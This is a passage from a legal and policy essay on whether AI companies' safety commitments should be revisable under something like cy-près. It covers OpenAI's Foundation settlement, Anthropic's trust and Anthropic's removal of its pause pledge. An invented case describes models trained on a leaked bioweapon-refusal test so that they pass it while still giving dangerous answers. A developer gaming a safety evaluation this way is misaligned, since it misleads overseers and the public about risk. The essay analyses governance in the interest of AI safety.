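Weiss thinks a structure like OpenAI's is worth defending only if it changes what the company does about safety without driving away so much money and talent that the public ends up worse off. He thinks OpenAI's capped-profit design and Anthropic's trust both struggle to meet these conditions. Fried and Reiter worry that independent guardians may do too much, while Weiss mostly expects them to be too weak or too poorly informed.

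His main argument is that an AI company depends on whoever supplies its money, computers and expertise, which gives those suppliers informal power whatever their voting rights. Guardians who care only about the public may still give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's settlement with Microsoft in October 2025 shows the scale of this dependence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI had been verified, whichever came first.

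Weiss also points out that outsiders usually know less about the technology than the people building it. An honest guardian can therefore make worse safety decisions than a conflicted insider, particularly if the danger is hard to see from outside. OpenAI's terms give the committee's chair access to information, which helps, but he still depends on the company's staff to tell him what matters.

Weiss is equally doubtful about profit caps. A large technology company may invest to get early access to a new product or to win customers for its cloud business, and a cap on its dividends doesn't reduce those benefits. Caps may even discourage safety spending, because an owner with a limited share of future gains has less reason to accept lower profits now in exchange for a safer and more valuable company later. If Weiss is right, the public lost little when OpenAI removed its caps.

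This analysis suggests that the attorneys general spent a year protecting the wrong thing. Weissman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 only partly supports his view, because the board did act, even though its decision did not last.

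Formal powers can still matter. A committee with the right to stop a release does not need to outspend Microsoft, and the company would have to break a contract or replace the committee's members to get past it. Weiss's argument about cost also fits small companies better than large ones. OpenAI raised $6 billion in October 2024 while its capped structure was still in place, and Anthropic's stock-market sale went ahead with its trust intact. But OpenAI said it needed a new structure to raise more, and nobody knows what either company could have raised without its safeguards.

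### Negotiating instead of going to court

The negotiation was slow, but it ended before the deal closed, so nobody had to unwind a finished transaction. Jennings took just over a year, and Bonta said in a statement reposted by TipRanks that his investigation had lasted a year and a half. Musk's litigation lasted more than two years and never reached the question of the charity's purpose. The court in *Queen of Angels* reached that question about six years after the hospital's board approved the lease.

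Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. Neither state's published document names an adviser on AI, and both leave the technical judgements to the Foundation's committee. A judge would have found those judgements even harder to make. OpenAI objected that Musk's proposed order would require a federal court to supervise its business decisions indefinitely, and it was probably right that no judge could do this well. Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year, which is more practical than court supervision for a company whose products change every few months. The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

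The trial made much more information public than the negotiation did. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, along with Brockman's diaries. The negotiation took place in private, and the public saw the agreed terms but not the documents behind them.

The states also gave little reasoning. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, including the claim that the transaction was financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither state published the calculation behind that claim or explained how much the Foundation should have received for the caps or for any control it gave up. A critic of the OpenAI settlement has no ruling to appeal, unlike the trustee of Farrer's fund.

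Many outsiders wrote to the attorneys general, and their letters may have helped to keep the nonprofit in control, although Jennings credited her office's engagement and Bonta's. But the objectors could not see the evidence, question witnesses or insist on an answer. The forty-six applicants in the Buck case had those rights because they took part in a trial. After the agreement was complete, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates said the company could still end up in control in many ways.

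Attorneys general also have interests of their own. The California memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state unless its boards' duties required otherwise. Bonta may have had good reasons to value these promises, but they do not help a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. Pennsylvania's attorney general also defended local jobs when Hershey's trustees wanted to sell the company, but he had to persuade a judge, while Bonta needed only OpenAI's agreement. Bonta and OpenAI can end the memorandum by written consent without hearing from anyone else.

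## Would controlled revision suit AI safety bodies?

Controlled revision lets a named body change a purpose, but only on stated grounds and within stated limits. Cy-près is the oldest working version. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ from it in almost every respect.

| Part | Cy-près | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for change | The purpose has failed or, under wider laws, has become wasteful or ineffective | None; enough votes or consents will do | None; the Foundation's approval will do |
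| Who decides | A judge or, in England, sometimes the Charity Commission | Apparently the founders and employees, voting together | The Foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Closeness to the old purpose | As near as possible, or at least consistent with the settlor's aims | No published rule | Charity law ties the Foundation's assets to its purpose |
| Who can object in court | The attorney general, the trustees and others the judge admits | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
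| Time limit | None | None published | None |

OpenAI's arrangement is the closer of the two to cy-près, because public officials can take the Foundation to court. But nobody has to show that anything has gone wrong before the company's mission changes. A charity and a Delaware purpose trust can both last forever, so a time limit would be new to both.

### Why a safety body needs some way to change

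A safety commitment usually refers to a test or a threshold, and these go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, at first relied on tests fixed in advance. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gave this up in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It also dropped some detailed rules about testing methods because new research could make them obsolete.

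Anthropic was loosening rules that bound it, so it is not a neutral source. But the same revision also added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. A trust that had frozen the original 2023 text would have kept the old tests and lacked the new threshold.

Founders also misjudge the conditions they will work in. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). A strict duty to publish every model would now alarm many people who share the founders' concern for safety, since nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. The founders also underestimated how much capital they would need.

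Another argument is that a lawful way to change a term makes evasion less tempting. People who cannot amend a term openly may describe the change as something smaller, as happened when the location of the Barnes gallery was treated as an administrative matter. Anthropic faced a similar temptation when it revised its policy for the third version. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its most capable future models "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It amended the policy openly instead. That was more honest, but it protected the public only to the extent that somebody outside the company could have refused the change.

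### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. If a model became capable enough to need safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company committed "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

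Anthropic had substantial reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

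Anthropic also thought that one company could not meet the later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". And it argued that a pause could make the world less safe, because if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

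The new policy still provides for delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it can match them. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

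Part of this would satisfy a court applying the wider cy-près laws, because a requirement that nobody can meet is impracticable. The argument from competition is weaker. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by then. It had therefore foreseen the difficulty, but the help did not come. A judge could treat the lack of government help as a new circumstance, or as the situation in which the pledge was meant to matter.

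How close a new purpose is to the old one depends on how broadly the old one is described, as it did when the Massachusetts court revised Francis Jackson's anti-slavery gift. If Anthropic's pledge was meant to reduce the total risk from AI, the new policy may serve that purpose as well as the old one did. If it was meant to keep Anthropic from building models it could not make safe, the company has abandoned it in most of the cases where keeping it would have required a sacrifice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as setting out the safeguards needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, which supports the narrower reading.

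No outsider had to choose between these readings. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", so the trustees can advise but have no veto. The Harvard Law Review had expected the trust to gain the power to elect most of the board by 2025, so the trustees may have had more influence than the rule gives them.

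Critics could respond only in public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. He added that it had changed requirements before when they were inconvenient. His complaint fits a change in May 2025, when Anthropic put one of its security standards into effect and, in the same month, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. The company replied that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be correct, but Anthropic was again assessing its own decision.

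The pledge was also a company policy outside the LTBT's terms, so no procedure for amending the trust would have covered it. Anyone who wants controlled revision of safety commitments has to decide which documents it applies to.

### Missions that cannot fail

Cy-près begins when a charitable purpose fails, for example because no lepers remain to be helped or a hospital has closed. It will always be possible to try to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, so a procedure that waited for either company's mission to fail would never start, however much the company changed the way it pursued that mission.

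The best reply is to apply the procedure to narrower terms, such as a release test, a condition for pausing, or a committee's right to stop a launch. These can become obsolete, and a judge or an expert can say whether they have. This is an inference from the cases, which mostly depended on specific words like "Marin" or "the whole debt". The drawback of this approach is that founders who know a specific term will be hard to change may leave it out, or put it in a policy that the board can rewrite.

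The founders of both companies are also alive. A judge applying cy-près has to guess at a donor's intentions from letters and old deeds, whereas Dario Amodei can still say what he meant. But the founders now hold valuable shares and manage the business, so their present views are partly those of an interested party. In *Zedra*, Zacaroli looked for the donor's intention at the time of the gift. A procedure could do the same for living founders by giving more weight to what they wrote when they made the commitment than to what they say when they want to be released from it. They could apply for a change and explain their reasons, but somebody else would decide whether to allow it.

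This would frustrate founders who have learned something since, but their new knowledge can support the ground for change. It should persuade a decider who has no shares in the company, and if it cannot, that is some reason to doubt it. Jesse Fried, who defends the shareholders' power to end Anthropic's trust, gives another reason not to rely on the present founders. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he says that people designing governance should imagine less congenial successors. He was criticising OpenAI's arrangement, but his point also applies to a founders' veto.

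### Control is harder to redirect than money

When a charity's purpose fails, a court can send its money to another cause. But the LTBT has almost no money. Its main asset is the right to choose directors, and the OpenAI Foundation's most important asset for safety is its control of the company. A judge who ended either body's role would have to give its control to somebody else, and the obvious candidates are the founders or investors that body was meant to restrain.

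Control also depends on other people's cooperation. A £600 million fund is worth the same whoever spends it, but a company loses much of its value to both its mission and its shareholders if its engineers leave, and no court can order them to stay.

Courts and officials can still supervise control of a company, though. Danish officials approve changes to the charters of foundations that own large companies, and the Pennsylvania court stopped the sale of Hershey long enough to examine it. In both places the outside body ruled on a particular change and left the business to its managers. The same limit would suit an AI company. An outside body could rule on whether a trust may give up its veto over releases, or on who should hold a vacant Class T share, without deciding which models the company should build.

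### Competition as a changed circumstance

A company under pressure can nearly always say that its rivals are less careful. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a February 2026 statement. Mowshowitz interprets its stock-market filing to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. If competition alone were enough to justify changing a commitment, every safety commitment would lapse as soon as it became expensive.

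Competition can still be relevant. Delaying a release for a year may not make the public any safer if an equally dangerous rival model is free to download. The decider therefore has to separate two claims that companies tend to conflate. The first is that the term costs the company money, which the founders could have expected. The second is that rivals' actions have stopped the term from reducing the danger it was meant to reduce. Only the second resembles the failure of a purpose, and the applicant should have to prove it.

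Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. When the company decides to go ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because its rivals' models already create much of that risk, its report must compare their capabilities and safeguards with its own. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto, which they lack over changes to the policy. But staff write the comparison, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must first approve it and decide that it matters enough to need the trustees' consent.

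### Slow courts and fast models

Fourteen months passed between Zacaroli's first judgment on Farrer's fund, in November 2020, and his choice of a new purpose in January 2022. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate.

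At those rates, the length of task a model can manage would grow roughly eight to eleven times between the two judgments. If a model could manage a one-hour task when the court found that the old purpose had failed, its successor could manage a day's work by the time the court chose a new purpose. The trustee's appeal took almost two more years. The comparison is rough, because the trend may not last and METR, the research group that devised the measure, calls its results above 16 hours unreliable. Managing longer tasks also does not make a model proportionately more dangerous. But a ruling on a particular safety test could easily concern a model that the company had already replaced.

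Anthropic's own procedure is much faster, too fast for a court to have heard a case about each version of its policy. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and its July 2026 edition lists five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Courts can act quickly when they have to. The order that stopped the Hershey sale went through an appeal in two weeks. The National Fund case was slow partly because it wasn't urgent, as the money had already been held for ninety years. A better way to avoid delay is to give judges fewer questions to decide. A panel of experts could approve new tests within weeks, and a court would handle only disputes about whether the panel had followed its rules or whether the company was trying to remove a core commitment. This division is an inference from the line between cy-près and equitable deviation, and it has the same weakness, since a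 company will want to classify as many changes as possible as technical.

### Whether pressure would win anyway

Some scholars doubt that any arrangement of votes and duties can hold a company to an unprofitable mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the problem amoral drift. Suppose a shareholder holds 100 shares worth $40 each in a company that spends money to avoid polluting. A buyer who plans to end that spending offers $50 a share. She dislikes the pollution, but her 100 shares will not decide the outcome, so refusing would forgo a $1,000 gain without preventing anything. If most shareholders reason this way, the takeover succeeds. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and cut the spending themselves.

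The Harvard Law Review's article applies the idea to AI companies but finds that the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", the people and firms a company cannot run without. These include engineers and the large technology companies that supply computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their shareholders, then gave shares to superstakeholders. OpenAI's employees were able to sell shares in a deal that closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Three months before the deal closed, the board dismissed Altman, and investors began to pull out of buying shares from staff. Microsoft promised jobs to everyone who left. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

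The article describes its account of the board's defeat as speculative. Staff may also have wanted Altman back because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly. But the incentives the article describes were real, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has not removed them. The founders' 50.1 per cent protects the company from a buyer like the one in Hart and Zingales's example. But its employees still own shares and, if Mowshowitz is right, can vote on whether to overrule the trust.

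The most serious objection to controlled revision is that it does not provide the money, staff or computing power a safety body needs. If a judge had upheld the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff might have gone to Microsoft anyway, leaving the charity with its terms but without the technology they applied to.

An outside decision-maker can still make a difference in less extreme cases. Pressure works best when the people under it can end it by agreeing. A board that needs someone else's approval cannot immediately give its staff or suppliers what they want, and it can tell them so. They would have to persuade someone who loses nothing when staff resign. The OpenAI settlement may show how well this works. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the settlement should its structure depress the price of a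 share sale. The states would then have to decide whether a low share price is a good enough reason.

The Harvard Law Review's article proposes changing the incentives directly. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals, as measured by an external referee like the LTBT. Companies could also borrow on terms that penalize abandoning the mission, for example with cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders do so, diluting everyone else's holding. The article acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that harm may appear long after a three-year award has paid out, and that few investors want such debt. It concludes that people who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Controlled revision is open to the same criticism if the company writes all the rules.

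### A trust with an obsolete test

An invented case shows the decider's task. In 2023 Ruth and Omar start an AI company called Kestrel and give a trust the power to block the release of any model that fails the "Lind test", a list of 500 requests for help in making a biological weapon, many of them disguised. A model passes if it refuses all 500. By 2026 the list has spread across the internet, and developers train their models on it. Every model passes, but testers who write new requests can still get dangerous answers within an afternoon.

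The trust has not failed under a strict rule, because Kestrel can keep running the Lind test on every new model, just as the trustee in *Latimer* could go on tending two burial lots. Delaware's statutory version of cy-près might therefore not apply. The English ground for charities fits much better, since the test is no longer a suitable and effective way to keep dangerous models off the market. A procedure for safety bodies would need a similarly broad ground, because a test is more likely to become useless than impossible to run.

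The trustees ask to replace the list with a harder test, in which outside experts spend four weeks writing new attacks on each model. A decider should approve this because the new test concerns the same danger and failure has the same result. Kestrel may fairly object that the experts could demand a standard no model can meet, which would turn a condition for release into a ban, so the order should say what counts as a pass. It could also let the trustees update the attacks without returning for approval each time.

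Kestrel's managers then ask to drop testing because two rivals test nothing and are taking its customers. They repeat Anthropic's argument that the least careful company will set the pace if the careful one shrinks. A decider should refuse. Ruth and Omar knew in 2023 that other companies might not test, and that was a reason for creating the trust. If the managers proved that a rival's free model already gives the same dangerous help, the decider might suspend the test for one release and require Kestrel to apply again before the next one. That would address the problem they proved without removing the trust's power.

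Finally, the trustees, the managers and the founders all ask to replace the test with a duty "to promote the good of humanity", and nobody opposes them. This proposal should fail too, even though it sounds close to the original because preventing biological attacks is good for humanity. The trustees could approve a model that helped with a weapon in one case if it did enough good elsewhere, and nobody could show that they had broken their duty. The trustee of Farrer's fund wanted a similarly open purpose, and the court preferred one close to the gift. If Delaware law governed the trust and its deed did not forbid the change, the same people could probably make it privately while Ruth and Omar were alive.

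### An expiry date or a review date

Suppose instead that the founders had set Kestrel's trust to end on 31 December 2028, with no power to revise it. Nobody could persuade a judge to weaken it early, and trustees who had drifted from its purpose could not declare it obsolete. But the useless test would remain in force for two more years, and Kestrel could advertise that every model had passed. Then the power to block releases would end, possibly just as the models became most dangerous. As the date approached, managers could hold back a risky model for a few months and release it after the trust had ended.

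The founders could allow renewal, but if the trust ends by default when nobody agrees, Kestrel gets what it wants by refusing to negotiate. The rule against perpetuities also favoured the living owners as time passed. That suited a family fund because the rule was meant to free those owners, whereas this trust is meant to restrain the living owners.

A date could instead trigger a review. Every two years an outside reviewer would have to ask whether the Lind test still worked, and the trust's power would continue until somebody replaced it. The reviewer in 2025 might have noticed that the list was circulating, even if the trustees and managers were both content with it. Cy-près lacks this check because a court normally waits for an applicant, and people who benefit from a useless safeguard have no reason to apply.

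Each review gives the company another chance to ask for weaker terms, and reviewers who repeatedly find nothing wrong may become less careful. Frequent reviews can also be less thorough. Anthropic moved its full model assessments from every three months to every six because the shorter interval made teams favour frequency over thorough testing. It also set another trigger, a fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. Kestrel's founders could similarly require a review after two years or after a large jump in capability, whichever came first. Combining this rule with a default of continuation seems the best of these time rules for a safety term, though the combination is an inference.

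### Designing the procedure

The most important choice is who decides. A judge is independent and can compel evidence, but knows little about AI. A public authority like Denmark's can build up experience, but it may protect a large employer. Experts know the subject, but the company often pays them. Under its policy, Anthropic wants its risk reports reviewed by experts who have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, a reason to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chooses these reviewers after consulting its board and the LTBT, and they can comment but not make decisions.

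Giving such people a vote on proposed changes would go further than Anthropic has. It would be safer if a court or an official appointed them, or if they established the facts and left the ruling to a judge. The California attorney general can already hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, so when he receives notice of a change, he could do something similar without a new law.

Someone also needs the right to object, because neither the PBC form nor the trust's enforcement clause gives the public that right. Letting the public sue over every decision would allow competitors and cranks to cause delays. A middle course could be to appoint and pay someone to argue against each request to weaken a term, even if everyone at the company supports the request. The Buck trial, where outsiders kept the case going, suggests how useful such opposition can be.

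Published reasons are easier to arrange. Anthropic already keeps old versions of its policy online, often with the changes marked, and commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can argue with its pause decision in detail because it explained the decision at length. But a new version can appear on the day it takes effect, which is too late for critics to influence it. A notice period, like the 21 days that California receives for some OpenAI changes, would be more useful if it covered both the proposal and the evidence. Some evidence about weapons could not safely be published, so in those cases the decider would need to see more than the public does.

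A procedure should also make it harder to loosen a test than to tighten one. Anthropic has a mild version of this for its published safety goals, which it will "strive to avoid" making less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them. A stricter rule would let trustees tighten a test at once but require outside approval and a waiting period to loosen it. The reason is that an unnecessary test wastes time and money, and the company will complain about it, while an inadequate one may allow irreversible harm.

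It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. When Anthropic tested less often but more thoroughly, it may have done either. The applicant should not classify its own request, and a change that does both should follow the procedure for loosening. Tightening needs a limit too, since trustees could set a test that nobody can pass, which would justify Fried and Reiter's worry about reckless guardians. Letting the company appeal against an impossible test would mostly solve this problem.

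Interim orders would cover the time before a decision. The simplest rule is that the old term stays in force while a request to loosen it is pending, so the applicant gains nothing by delaying. The decider would also need a power to hold back a particular release when the old test is plainly useless. At a four-month doubling time, a 30-day pause would set a company back about a quarter of one doubling in task length relative to rivals that keep going, so the order should expire unless the decider renews it with reasons. The Hershey order shows that a court can halt a transaction at short notice. The case for a temporary stop is stronger for some model releases than it was for the Hershey sale, because a postponed share sale can still go ahead the next year, but a company cannot recall a model once its weights are public.
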